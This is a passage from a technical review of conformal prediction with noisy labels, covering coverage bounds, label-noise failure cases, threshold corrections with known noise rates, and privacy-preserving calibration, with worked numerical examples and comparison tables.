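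The two measures can differ greatly. If a clerk rounds tumour diameters to whole millimetres, nearly every recorded value is slightly wrong, so r is close to 1 and the bound 1 − α − r is useless. But rounding shifts each score by at most half a millimetre, so the gap between the score distributions is small if the model's errors range over many millimetres. The user cannot compute this gap without clean scores. Paul and Kuchibhotla consider the practical value of such bounds for conformal prediction debatable, because the loss of coverage vanishes only if the two distributions become more alike as the amount of data grows. Label noise gives no reason to expect this, since collecting ten times as many labels with the same error rate does not reduce the possible loss.

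Better labels reduce the loss of coverage, and Barber and colleagues offer a way to use labels of mixed quality. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile. The bound on the loss is weighted too. Suppose specialists labelled 500 scans with 1% errors and a crowd labelled another 500 with 9%. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of about 10 percentage points. Giving the crowd's labels zero weight reduces that to about 2 points but halves the calibration set.

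Einbinder and colleagues turn the result of Barber and colleagues into a correction for label noise, but their printed formula has a sign error. They write that if the total variation distance between Y and Ỹ is at most ε, calibrating at α′ = α + 2nε/(n+1) gives clean coverage of at least 1 − α. The plus should be a minus, because a higher miscoverage level lowers the threshold and makes the sets smaller, and the correction is meant to prevent sets that are too small. For α = 0.1, ε = 0.03 and a large calibration set, the printed formula gives α′ = 0.16, while the formula with a minus sign gives 0.04. The 2022 preprint already had the plus sign, but not the factor of two.

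The distance in the formula is also wrong. It compares the distributions of the labels alone, whereas Barber and colleagues compare the distributions of input-label pairs. If a labeller calls as many benign scans malignant as malignant scans benign, the class frequencies stay the same and the distance is zero. The formula would then give no correction, even with the right sign, although coverage could still fall by as much as r. Einbinder and colleagues warn that the strategy may not be very useful, because the distance behaves badly and is hard to estimate. Calibrating at α − r avoids both the wrong sign and the wrong distance.

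### Mistakes that the labeller and the model share

With some kinds of noise, coverage falls to exactly the bound, 1 − α − r. Suppose a model and a human labeller classify the same scans, and each prediction set contains only the model's first choice.

| Share of scans | Model's first choice | Noisy label | Set contains noisy label | Set contains clean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
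| 10% | Wrong | The same wrong label | Yes | No |
| 5% | Wrong | Right | No | No |

Coverage is 85% + 10% = 95% on the noisy labels and 85% on the clean labels. The labeller is wrong on 10% of scans, so the drop in coverage equals the labeller's error rate, r, and no guarantee based only on r can rule out a drop this large.

Plain calibration can produce such sets. If the model's first choice always scores lower than every other label, and the user asks for 94% coverage with 5,000 calibration scans, the threshold almost always admits only the first choice. (At a target of exactly 95%, whether a second label gets in would depend on chance.) The sets then miss 15% of the true labels instead of the 6% the user expects. Calibrating at α − r does not help, because r = 0.10 is larger than α = 0.06.

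A user cannot detect this problem from the noisy data alone. A second hospital could have exactly the same scans, recorded labels and model, but with every recorded label correct. There the model is right on 95% of scans, and the sets have 95% clean coverage. Every quantity that a user can compute from the inputs, the scores and the recorded labels is the same in both hospitals, so any test for shared mistakes must give the same result in both. Any method that enlarges the sets enough for the first hospital also enlarges them in the second, where they were already large enough. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two hospitals. Barber and colleagues similarly conclude that, with drifting data, nobody can tell in advance whether to expect over-coverage or under-coverage without further assumptions.

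Information from outside the data changes this. Suppose the first hospital learns that its labeller is wrong on 10% of scans. The model disagrees with the labeller on only 5% of scans, so it must repeat at least half of the labeller's mistakes. The true coverage of the one-label sets is then between 85% and 95%. High agreement with a labeller known to be fallible is a warning sign, although users will often take it as proof of a good model.

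A model can make the same mistakes as the annotators because it learned from the same group's labels, or because some scans misleadingly look benign to people and models alike. The risk is obvious if another model wrote the labels. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* deals with a related medical problem, where the label is the treatment that would work best for a patient. Nobody observes that label, so the method estimates it from outcome data, and the estimates can be wrong. A score based on similar estimates may well repeat their errors. The authors give errors in the estimated labels as a reason for building randomness into their procedure.

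In an appendix to the 2022 preprint, Einbinder and colleagues test a noise pattern that imitates shared mistakes. They use the same ten-class artificial data as in their other simulations, with a 90% target and 5% of labels changed. The pattern, "wrong to right", changes labels only in cases the model got wrong, and replaces them with the model's own answer. Clean coverage fell to about 85% with the HPS score and about 87% with APS. The HPS result matches the lower limit of 1 − α − r = 85%, so the sets missed the true label in practically all the relabelled cases. For APS, the net loss of three points implies that the sets still held the true label in some of those cases.

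The preprint describes this pattern as adversarial and unlikely without a malicious attacker. That seems too optimistic, because a tired annotator who sees the model's suggestion and accepts it whenever in doubt would produce much the same labels.

### For any noise, a score that fails

The same label noise can lower coverage with some scores and be harmless with others. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the noisy labels have a different distribution from the clean ones, there is a score for which plain calibration on the noisy labels gives lower clean coverage than calibration on clean labels.

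The proof constructs the score from the set A of labels that the noise makes more common. Labels in A score 0 and all others score 1. The threshold is 0 if at least k of the n calibration labels belong to A, and 1 otherwise. A threshold of 0 makes every prediction set equal to A, and a threshold of 1 makes every set contain all the labels. Noisy calibration sets contain more labels from A on average than clean ones, so they produce the threshold 0 more often, which lowers clean coverage.

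As printed, the proposition does not apply to noise that leaves the class frequencies unchanged, because its score ignores the input. This can be fixed by defining A as the set of input–label pairs that the noise makes more common. The rest of the argument stays the same, and the proposition then applies to all noise that changes the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

The proposition implies very little for a user who has already chosen a score. The bad score depends on the noise, and nobody would choose it for a real task. HPS with a reasonable model still over-covers under uniform noise. The proposition also compares clean coverage after noisy calibration with clean coverage after clean calibration, and the first can be lower than the second and still meet the target. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and the records list all of them as healthy. The score from the proof gives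 "healthy" 0 and "diseased" 1. With a 90% target and 999 patients, clean and noisy labels both lead to a threshold of 0 with near certainty. Every set is then {healthy}, and clean coverage is 95% either way.

At a 96% target, clean and noisy labels usually give different thresholds. The threshold is now the 960th smallest score. With noisy labels it is still 0, so clean coverage stays at 95%, one point below the target. Clean labels include about 949 healthy patients on average, so more than nine times in ten the threshold is 1 and the sets contain both labels. Einbinder and colleagues similarly remark that noise must be large enough before coverage drops below 1 − α.

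The appendix of the journal article contains a result in the other direction, which fixes a score first and then chooses the noise. The labels are numerical and the score is |f(x) − y|. The noise multiplies every label by a constant β between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the mean of these shrunken labels. If the target coverage 1 − α is high enough, the sets then cover the clean label with probability at most 1 − α.

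Coverage of the true values can fall to zero, and not only when the target coverage is high. Suppose all tumours measure between 19 and 21 mm, with a mean of 20 mm whatever the scan shows, and an instrument reads exactly 10% low every time, with no random error. The recorded values then lie between 17.1 and 18.9 mm, and the model predicts 18 mm. No noisy score exceeds 0.9 mm, so the prediction interval lies within 17.1 to 18.9 mm. It contains at least 90% of the recorded values but none of the true ones.

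For classification, one can build harmful noise for nearly any score. Suppose the noise replaces the true label with the lowest-scoring label in the share r of cases whose true labels score highest. If these new labels all score below the threshold, they add r to the share of noisy scores at or below it. Since the threshold is set so that this share is 1 − α, only 1 − α − r of the clean scores lie at or below it, and clean coverage drops to the limit.

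Einbinder and colleagues tried a step-by-step version of this attack. Their algorithm computes the threshold, finds the calibration case above it whose score would fall most with a new label, changes that label, and repeats. With 5% of labels changed, coverage fell to about 85%, which they describe as the largest drop theoretically possible. The attacker must know the model's scores, so ordinary noise will rarely be this damaging. A milder pattern, which swaps the labels of the classes the model confuses most, reduced the neural network's coverage only to about 89%.

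### A rare class recorded as a common one

A much more plausible cause of low coverage is that annotators overlook a rare class. This kind of noise reduced coverage in a ten-class simulation by Einbinder and colleagues. They switched labels between the rarest class and the most frequent one, and if this changed fewer than 5% of all labels, they went on to the next rarest class. The training labels had the same noise as the calibration labels. Coverage fell further with HPS than with APS.

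Training on the same noise explains much of this. A model trained on rare cases mislabeled with the common label learns to give them that label, so its mistakes match those in the calibration set. The wrong labels then get low scores and the true labels get high scores, which increases the last term of the identity. A better model of the noisy labels would not prevent this. According to the 2022 preprint, the oracle in these simulations outputs the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, and the journal article cites the experiment as a case where even the oracle can cover too little.

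Einbinder and colleagues conclude from the gap between the scores that the choice of score matters, but they do not explain the gap. One likely reason is that APS sets tend to be larger than HPS sets on uncertain inputs, so they are more likely to include a rare label. This helps, but APS does not guarantee coverage here either.

With r = 0.05, marginal coverage in this experiment cannot fall by more than about five points, but coverage of the rare class can fall much further. In the earlier example, 5% of patients have a disease that never appears in the records. Suppose the hospital now trains its model on these records. Because no training label is "diseased", the model gives every patient a probability of 1 for "healthy". All calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 0 and every prediction set is {healthy}.

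| Group | Patients out of 1,000 | Sets that contain the clean label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Diseased | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Measured against the recorded labels, the sets look ideal, with 100% coverage and one label each. Clean marginal coverage is 95%, which meets the 90% promise, so the system would pass an audit with perfect labels if the audit reported only the overall rate. Calibrating at α − r = 0.05 doesn't change the sets, because the threshold is still 0. That correction only restores marginal coverage, which was already above 90%.

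Clean calibration labels would expose this failure, though they would not by themselves prevent it. With clean labels, the user could compute coverage separately for each true class and see that the sets missed all 50 diseased patients. The noisy records label no patients as diseased, so the user cannot run this check on them.

Calibrating each class separately makes the threshold for "diseased" infinite here, because no case of disease was recorded. Every set then includes that label, so the sets cover the sick but are useless for telling them from the healthy.

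A few correct records are enough to remove this accidental protection. Suppose that out of 1,000 diseased patients, doctors recognise the 600 with clear symptoms and record the 400 with faint symptoms as healthy. Suppose also that they record no healthy patients as diseased. The threshold for "diseased" then comes from the 600 recognised patients, and the sets cover 90% of them, or 540. If the faint cases all score above the threshold, the sets miss all 400, so coverage of the diseased is 54% instead of the promised 90%.

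Sesia and colleagues measure this shift for each class k with Δₖ(t), which is the share of true members of the class whose score for label k is at most t, minus the same share among the cases recorded as k. With label-conditional calibration on noisy labels, clean coverage for class k is at least 1 − α plus the expected value of Δₖ at the threshold, whatever the noise. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(nₖ + 1), where nₖ is the number of calibration cases recorded as k. For the diseased patients, the two shares are 0.54 and 0.90, so Δ is −0.36.

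The size of the drop depends on which patients the doctors overlook. If they had missed 400 of the 1,000 at random, the remaining 600 would be a random sample of the sick patients. Both shares would be about 0.90, and the class would keep its 90% coverage despite the same number of wrong labels.

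## Correcting the threshold when the noise rates are known

If the noise is uniform and the user knows its rate ε, a simple change to the threshold restores the intended coverage. Under uniform noise, noisy coverage is a weighted average of clean coverage and the mean set fraction G(q). To get a clean coverage of 1−α, the user therefore needs the threshold q at which

noisy coverage = (1−α)(1−ε) + ε G(q).

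Suppose K = 10, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and the prediction sets contain 1.5 labels on average, so G(q) = 0.15. The right side is then 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, so the correct threshold is the 75th percentile of the noisy scores, whereas plain calibration uses the 90th.

Counting labels gives the same result. Of 1,000 calibration cases, about 800 keep their true label and 200 get a random one. Sets with 90% clean coverage contain 720 of the 800 kept labels and 30 of the 200 random ones (15%), or 750 in total. By the earlier lower bound on G(q), plain calibration needs sets that contain about half of all labels here.

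Because G(q) depends on q, the user has to search for the threshold. For each candidate q, Penso and colleagues' procedure, Noise-Aware Conformal Prediction, computes the share of noisy calibration scores at or below q and the average set size divided by K. From these it estimates clean coverage with the uniform-noise equation, then selects a q for which the estimate is 1−α. The estimate is a difference of two increasing functions, so it can fall as q rises. Penso and colleagues therefore search a grid and take the largest solution. They prove that every solution lies between two percentiles of the noisy scores, here the 73.5th and the 92nd.

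In their tests, this correction removed almost all the damage caused by the noise. They added uniform noise with ε = 0.2 to the calibration labels of ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, and aimed for 90% coverage with the HPS score. Without the correction, the prediction sets contained 501 labels on average. With it, they contained 3.6, as many as with clean labels, and covered the true label 90.0% of the time.

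### One corrected threshold for each class

Sesia and colleagues handle any class-dependent noise and guarantee coverage within each true class. Their method uses Δₖ(t), defined earlier as the share of true members of class k that score at most t minus the same share for recorded members. They call it the coverage inflation factor. A user who knew Δₖ could choose the t at which the recorded share plus Δₖ(t) equals 1−α. Δₖ can be computed without the true labels if the recorded label is independent of the input given the true label.

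The computation starts from the matrix M, where Mₖₗ is the probability that a case recorded as k truly belongs to class l. Bayes' rule gives M from the class frequencies and the transition matrix T, which contains the probability of each recorded label given the true label. For the earlier medical scans, of which 70% are normal, 20% benign and 10% malignant, M is as follows.

| Recorded label | Truly normal | Truly benign | Truly malignant |
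|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Benign | 0 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Malignant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores of the scans recorded as benign are thus a mixture, with 90.5% of the weight on truly benign scans and 9.5% on malignant ones. The inverse matrix V = M⁻¹ undoes the mixing. Let F̃ₗᵏ(t) be the share of cases recorded as l whose score for label k is at most t. Then

Δₖ(t) = (Vₖₖ − 1) F̃ₖᵏ(t) + Σ Vₖₗ F̃ₗᵏ(t),

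where the sum runs over all l other than k. The user knows V and can count the shares in the noisy data, which gives the plug-in estimate Δ̂ₖ(t).

For benign scans, Δ is 0.105 times the difference between the share of scans recorded as benign whose "benign" score is at most t and the same share for scans recorded as malignant. If these shares are 90% and 40% at the plain threshold, Δ is 0.053, and plain calibration covers 95.3% of the truly benign scans. If the model gives malignant scans such low "benign" scores that the second share is 95%, Δ is slightly negative, and plain calibration covers less than 90% of the truly benign scans.

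For malignant scans, Δ is zero, even though annotators label a fifth of them benign. Every scan recorded as malignant is malignant, and under the independence assumption these scans are a random sample of the class. That assumption fails in the earlier example where doctors overlooked the patients with faint symptoms, and coverage of diseased patients fell to 54%. M has the same kind of row there, so the estimated Δ would again be zero despite the drop in coverage.

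The threshold rule adds a margin δ for sampling error. Sort the nₖ scores of the cases recorded as k, and write S₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest. The threshold for class k is the S₍ᵢ₎ with the smallest i that satisfies

i/nₖ ≥ 1 − α − Δ̂ₖ(S₍ᵢ₎) + δ.

If no i satisfies this, label k goes into every set. The margin is

δ = c(nₖ) + (2 Σ|Vₖₗ| / √n\*) × min{ K√(π/2), 1/√n\* + √((ln 2K + ln n\*)/2) },

where the sum again leaves out l = k, and n\* is the number of calibration cases under the rarest recorded label. The term c(nₖ) allows for sampling error in the share of recorded members of class k below the threshold. It is about 0.63/√nₖ, and users can simulate it exactly. The rest of the formula allows for error in Δ̂ₖ.

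With this margin, every class has clean coverage of at least 1−α, provided that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the independence assumption holds and the user knows V. The proof works for any model, even one that ranks the classes badly. Sesia and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 1−α from above as the data grow, under further conditions on the scores, including that Δₖ does not fall too far below zero. With uniform noise, equally common recorded labels and a 90% target, this last condition holds automatically in large samples for ε up to about 0.17 with two classes and 0.11 with five.

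### How many labels the correction needs

The margin sets the procedure's target clean coverage to 1−α+δ. For ten equally common classes with ε = 0.2 and a 90% target, the formula gives these values.

| Calibration cases per class | Margin δ | Clean coverage aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | Over 100% |
| 250 | 0.10 | About 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 92% |

With 100 cases per class, the rule almost never finds a suitable threshold, and the sets contain nearly all ten labels. Plain calibration is better, with about five labels per set. With 1,000 cases per class, or 10,000 in total, the corrected sets cover 95% of the true labels and, if the model is accurate, are much smaller than the plain sets.

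When the noise is mild, the margin can enlarge the prediction sets more than the correction shrinks them. In a calibration set of 999 scans, about 210 have the recorded label "benign" and 80 "malignant". The margin for benign scans is about 0.086, more than the 0.053 of over-coverage that the correction would remove. For malignant scans it is about 0.07, although plain calibration already gives the right coverage. The full procedure would therefore give larger sets than plain calibration in both classes.

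Sesia and colleagues therefore offer an "optimistic" variant, which uses the lower of the plain and corrected thresholds for each class. The lower of two estimates is more likely to be too low, so coverage is not automatic. They prove that it still holds if Δₖ(t) is at least δ − (1−α)/nₖ at every t. But as printed, this condition fails for any calibration set of useful size. At the highest possible score, both shares in the definition of Δₖ are 1, so Δₖ is zero. The condition then requires δ to be at most (1−α)/nₖ, which is 0.0009 for 1,000 cases. In the example, δ is 0.05.

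The guarantee holds again if we require the inequality only at the thresholds that the procedure selects. In the ten-class example, with a reasonably accurate model, Δₖ is around 0.15 at those thresholds, well above δ. A user who relies on the optimistic variant assumes that plain calibration over-covers by more than the margin.

### When the user knows the noise only within limits

Another version of the method replaces the exact V with a confidence region for its entries. For uniform noise and equally common recorded labels, an interval for ε is enough. The inflation factor is then

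Δₖ(t) = ε/(1−ε) × (1 − 1/K) × Dₖ(t),

where Dₖ(t) is the share of cases recorded as k whose score for k is at most t, minus the average of the same share over the other recorded labels. For any reasonable model, Dₖ is positive, so more noise means more over-coverage.

The lower end of the interval therefore determines how far the sets can shrink. A method that must be valid for every ε in the interval can remove only the over-coverage that would exist at the smallest ε. If ε might be zero, the plain threshold might already be right, and lowering it could push coverage below the target.

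The published formula is stricter still. It uses the lower end of the interval for ε/(1−ε), then subtracts the interval's width times the absolute value of Dₖ to protect against a negative Dₖ. In the example with 1.5 labels per set, Dₖ is about 0.67, and knowing that ε = 0.2 lowers the target percentile by 15 points, from 90 to 75. If the user only knows that ε lies between 0.15 and 0.20, the lower end alone would justify lowering the percentile by about 10.6 points, but the formula lowers it by only 6.2. If the lower end of ε/(1−ε) is less than half the upper end, the formula raises the threshold. Using the lower end when Dₖ is positive and the upper end when it is negative would seem to give enough protection while being less conservative.

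Sesia and colleagues tested this version on simulated data with two, four and eight classes, 10,000 calibration cases and a true ε of 0.2. They fixed the upper limit at 0.2 and varied the lower one. Coverage within each class stayed valid, and the sets shrank as the lower limit rose. They suggest a 99% confidence level for the interval, because the margin must also allow for the chance that the interval misses the true value.

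### Marginal coverage with many classes

Label-conditional coverage divides the calibration data among the classes, which quickly becomes expensive when there are many of them. A user who only needs marginal coverage can pool the data and correct a single threshold. For class-dependent noise, clean coverage at a threshold q is

Σₖ Σₗ (T⁻¹)ₗₖ × P(k ∈ C(X), Ỹ = l).

Each probability is the share of all cases that have recorded label l and a prediction set containing k, and the user can count these cases. Unlike M, the transition matrix T does not depend on how common each class is. A T from one hospital may therefore apply to another where malignant cases are more common, if the annotators make the same mistakes in both.

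The formula requires an invertible T. If annotators record every diseased patient as healthy, the rows for "healthy" and "diseased" are identical, so T has no inverse and no correction of this kind exists. When two rows are nearly identical, the inverse has large entries, which magnify sampling errors.

Several groups use equivalent estimates of clean coverage but different margins. Penso and colleagues say that, before any margin is applied, their method gives the same threshold as the marginal version of Sesia and colleagues' method and the method in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson et al., 2024). *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage* (Bortolotti, Wang et al., 2025) analyses the error in the total estimate directly, instead of adding up worst-case errors for separate labels.

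All four methods assume class-dependent noise with known rates, and Penso and colleagues prove their margin only for uniform noise. That margin is

(1+ε)/(1−ε) × √(ln(4/p) / 2n),

where p is the accepted probability of drawing a calibration set for which the guarantee fails. The factor (1+ε)/(1−ε) comes from the coverage estimate, which combines the errors in noisy coverage and in G(q) and divides by 1−ε. The number of classes does not appear.

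The next table compares the margins for uniform noise with ε = 0.2. Penso and colleagues report the values for the first three methods, using p = 0.001 for their own method. The last column is c(n), the margin that Bortolotti and colleagues give for uniform noise.

| Data | Classes | n | Sesia and colleagues | Clarkson and co-authors | Penso and colleagues | Bortolotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
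| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.163 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 5,000 | 0.382 | 0.176 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.466 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

At a 90% target, a margin above 0.1 forces every prediction set to contain all labels, which makes the method useless. The margin of Sesia and colleagues exceeds 0.1 at 100 classes, and that of Clarkson and colleagues does so at 200.

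If the total n is fixed, the average class has n/K cases, and Sesia's margin grows roughly like √(K ln K). Penso and colleagues describe the growth as log K for Sesia's margin and √K for Clarkson's, which makes Sesia's look slower, but their comparison holds the size of the rarest class fixed. For uniform noise and equally common classes, Clarkson's margin is close to 2ε(1−1/K)/(1−ε) × √(πK/n), which reproduces the 0.036 and 0.177 in the table.

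Bortolotti and colleagues have the smallest margin partly because their guarantee is weaker. Like Sesia and Clarkson, they guarantee coverage on average over possible calibration sets. Penso and colleagues guarantee coverage for 99.9% of individual calibration sets, which is closer to what someone with only one calibration set wants.

In the January 2025 version, the theorem behind c(n) also seems to give a margin that is slightly too small. The estimate of clean coverage divides by 1−ε, which magnifies the sampling error, but c(n) does not depend on ε. With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.2, dividing c(n) by 0.8 would raise the margin from 0.020 to 0.025, and the error in G(q) could add a little more. The margin would still be small and independent of K.

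For other class-dependent noise, Bortolotti and colleagues split T⁻¹ into a part that behaves like the inverse for uniform noise and a remainder, choosing the split that minimises the margin. In the worst case this margin scales as √(ln(Kn)/n), so it grows slowly with K. They also offer an approximate margin, which they compute by simulating the sampling error as a random Gaussian curve. It shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of classes, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. In their simulations it gave the smallest sets when wrong labels tended to fall within groups of related classes. Penso and colleagues consider the available margins for general noise matrices ineffective when there are many classes.

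### Measured coverage and set size

Penso and colleagues compared the first three methods on the same four image collections, with a ResNet-18 classifier and 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. The next table gives the mean set size for the HPS score, with clean coverage in brackets.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.9 (90.0%) | 2.0 (90.0%) | 3.8 (90.0%) | 3.6 (90.0%) |
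| Plain, noisy labels | 5.1 (99.8%) | 50.1 (99.9%) | 98.3 (99.8%) | 501.3 (100.0%) |
| Corrected, no margin | 0.9 (90.0%) | 2.0 (89.9%) | 3.5 (89.3%) | 3.6 (90.0%) |
| Sesia and colleagues | 1.1 (96.0%) | 100 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Clarkson and co-authors | 1.1 (95.7%) | 11.1 (98.7%) | 200 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Penso and colleagues | 1.1 (95.9%) | 2.5 (93.0%) | 7.0 (93.6%) | 4.8 (91.9%) |

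The plain sets contain about half of all labels in every column, as expected from the lower bound 1 − α/ε = 0.5 in the uniform noise equation. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is right more than 90% of the time, so some sets must be empty to bring coverage down to exactly 90%, and the average set size falls below one.

The margins account for most of the differences between the corrected methods. On ImageNet, the margin used by Penso and colleagues raises the intended coverage to 91.9%, and their method achieves it. Without a margin, the correction came within one percentage point of the 90% target on all four collections, and Penso and colleagues conclude that all the proven margins are very conservative. A user who can accept a small shortfall could leave the margin out, but coverage varies between calibration sets. On TinyImageNet, average coverage was already below 90%, with a standard deviation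 of 0.8 points. The comparison does not include the method of Bortolotti and colleagues, whose smaller margins would produce sets closer to those in the row without a margin.

All these tests used noise that exactly fits the assumptions. So did the main simulations by Sesia and colleagues, which had four classes, uniform noise up to ε = 0.2 and a random forest trained on 10,000 noisy examples. Plain calibration gave prediction sets that stayed too large even as calibration labels were added. The corrected sets shrank as the calibration set grew, and with enough data the optimistic variant gave smaller sets than either plain calibration or the full margin.

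### Human labels that do not fit the noise model

Sesia and colleagues tested the correction on human labelling errors using CIFAR-10H. They gave each image one label drawn from its annotators' answers and treated the original CIFAR-10 label as the truth. The two labels differed on 4.6% of the images. The researchers modelled the errors as uniform noise with ε = 0.051, although human mistakes are not uniform. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and the target was 90% marginal coverage. Over 50 random splits with 500 to 9,500 calibration images, plain calibration covered the true label more than 90% of the time. The optimistic variant kept valid coverage, and its prediction sets became smaller as the calibration set grew. For label-conditional coverage, the correction needed more data to make a noticeable difference, because each of the ten classes has its own threshold, computed from a tenth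 of the images.

This is encouraging, but the margin may have hidden an error in the noise model. In the CIFAR-10H experiment by Einbinder and colleagues, human errors raised coverage by one or two points less than uniform noise would have. A correction based on uniform noise would therefore lower coverage one or two points too far. With several thousand images, the method's margin is large enough to offset much of that loss.

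Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment with 250 random splits and added their own marginal method. It kept valid coverage with smaller prediction sets than plain calibration, even with few calibration images. The label-conditional method of Sesia and colleagues gave much larger prediction sets with fewer than 1,000 calibration images. With nearly 10,000, the difference was modest, which makes the label-conditional method's stronger guarantee more attractive.

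Their second test used BigEarthNet, a set of satellite images with land-cover labels. A later revision corrected some of the labels, so they treated the original labels as noisy and the revised ones as clean. They grouped the labels into six classes, whose frequencies range from 69% to 0.1%, and estimated T on the training data. The marginal correction reached valid coverage and gave smaller sets than plain calibration as the calibration set grew. But plain and corrected sets all averaged between about 1.30 and 1.36 labels, so the correction removed at most a few hundredths of a label per set. Label-conditional sets were much larger, because only about one image in a thousand belongs to the rarest class.

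### Correcting the scores instead

Penso and Goldberger's *A Conformal Prediction Score That Is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) describes the alternative mentioned earlier, which calibrates on estimates of the clean scores. This method needs no threshold equation, but it has no finite-sample guarantee for the clean label. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* covers both this method and the threshold correction.

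A good estimate of each score does not ensure the right threshold. The threshold depends on the upper end of the score distribution, and averaging over possible true labels tends to pull extreme scores towards the middle. The estimates can therefore be right on average but still give the wrong 90th percentile. Penso and colleagues did not test this score on the four image collections, so their results do not show how it compares with the corrected thresholds. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that their own correction could be combined with such a score.

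### Labels randomised for privacy

Privacy protection is the clearest case in which the user knows the noise exactly. Suppose a company wants to calibrate a diagnostic model on data from patients who do not trust the company with their diagnoses. Each patient's device can randomise the diagnosis before sending it. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard rule called randomised response, which keeps the true label with probability e^λ/(K−1+e^λ) and otherwise sends one of the other labels at random.

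The number λ sets the level of privacy. Whatever label the company receives, that label is at most e^λ times as likely under one true diagnosis as under another, so a small λ means strong privacy. The rule is the same as uniform noise with

ε = K / (K − 1 + e^λ).

The noise the device draws does not depend on the scan, so the independence assumption holds by design, and the company can apply the threshold correction for uniform noise directly. The correction undoes only the randomisation, so any errors in the doctors' original diagnoses remain in the data.

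The margin of Noise-Aware Conformal Prediction does not depend on the number of classes K when ε is fixed, but under privacy ε depends on K, so the margin does too. For λ = 4 and p = 0.001, the formulas give the following calibration set sizes for a margin of 0.03.

| Classes | ε | Recorded labels that are true | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.157 | 86% | 8,700 |
| 100 | 0.651 | 36% | 103,000 |
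| 1,000 | 0.949 | 5% | 6.8 million |

Stronger privacy quickly becomes expensive too. With ten classes and λ = 1, ε rises to 0.85 and the requirement to about 740,000 cases.

Penso and colleagues offer a second procedure that avoids this dependence on K by randomising scores instead of labels. The company sends the model to the patients' devices, which compute the scores of the true labels locally. It then searches for the threshold in rounds. In each round it asks a new group whether their scores are below a candidate q, and raises or lowers q according to the answers. The devices randomise each yes-or-no answer, and with λ = 4 they answer truthfully 98% of the time, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. The company corrects the share of "yes" answers for the known error rate. (The printed algorithm divides the answers of one round by the number of all patients, but it should divide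 by the number asked in that round.)

Each patient answers only once, so ten rounds with 100,000 patients leave 10,000 answers per round. The score procedure also keeps the scans private, whereas the label procedure sends them to the company unprotected. But the score procedure requires the company to share its model, and the patients' devices must be able to run it. The label procedure suits a company that has few classes and wants to keep its model secret, while the score procedure is better when there are many classes or the inputs are as sensitive as the labels.

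## Noise that depends on the input, when true probabilities cannot be recovered

Under input-dependent noise, each input x has its own flip rate r(x), which cannot be determined from the recorded labels. The corrections in the previous section use one error matrix for all inputs, so they don't account for this variation. In some cases, calibration without correction still covers the clean label even though r(x) is unknown.

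### One noisy probability fits many clean ones

Consider scans with only two classes, benign and malignant. At some input x, let p be the probability that the clean label is malignant, and let the annotator flip either label with probability r. The recorded label is then malignant with probability

p̃ = p(1−r) + (1−p)r.

Very different values of p and r give the same p̃.

| Clean probability p | Flip rate r | Noisy probability p̃ |
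|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the first row, scans like x are truly ambiguous and the annotator makes no mistakes. In the last row, all of them are malignant and the annotator mislabels 30%. The set {malignant} contains the clean label 70% of the time in the first row and 100% in the last. The recorded labels have the same distribution in both, so collecting more of them only gives a better estimate of 0.70. Noisy labels alone are therefore not enough to recover calibrated clean probabilities.

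The average error rate is not enough to recover the true probabilities. Suppose the noisy probability of malignancy, p̃, is 0.70 for every scan, and 15% of all labels are wrong. The annotator may flip 15% of the labels on every kind of scan, in which case the true probability p is about 0.79 throughout. Or the annotator may flip 30% of the labels on half of the scans and none on the other half, in which case p is 1.00 on the first half and 0.70 on the second. The set {malignant} has 79% clean coverage in the first case and 85% in the second.

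A flip rate that was the same for all inputs would be much easier to estimate. It would be the share of certainly malignant scans that were recorded as benign. If the rate varies with the input, that share gives the error rate only for scans that are this easy to classify.

Many methods, including the matrix-based corrections of Sesia and colleagues, avoid this difficulty by assuming that the noise depends only on the clean label. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* makes the same assumption for numerical labels and describes it as common. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies thresholds that change as data arrive. It covers only uniform noise with a known rate and leaves weaker assumptions to future work.

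### Two classes with symmetric flips

With two classes, plain calibration can be safe without any knowledge of r(x). The noise has to be symmetric, meaning that at a given input the annotator is equally likely to flip either label, and r(x) has to be below one half. Subtracting 1/2 from the formula for p̃ gives

p̃ − 1/2 = p(1−r) + (1−p)r − 1/2 = (1−2r)p − (1−2r)/2 = (1−2r)(p − 1/2).

The factor 1−2r lies between 0 and 1, so p̃ is on the same side of 1/2 as p, but closer to it. The more likely label therefore stays the same. For p = 0.9, a flip rate of 0.02 on sharp scans gives p̃ = 0.884, and a flip rate of 0.40 on blurred scans gives p̃ = 0.58, so malignant is the more likely label in both cases.

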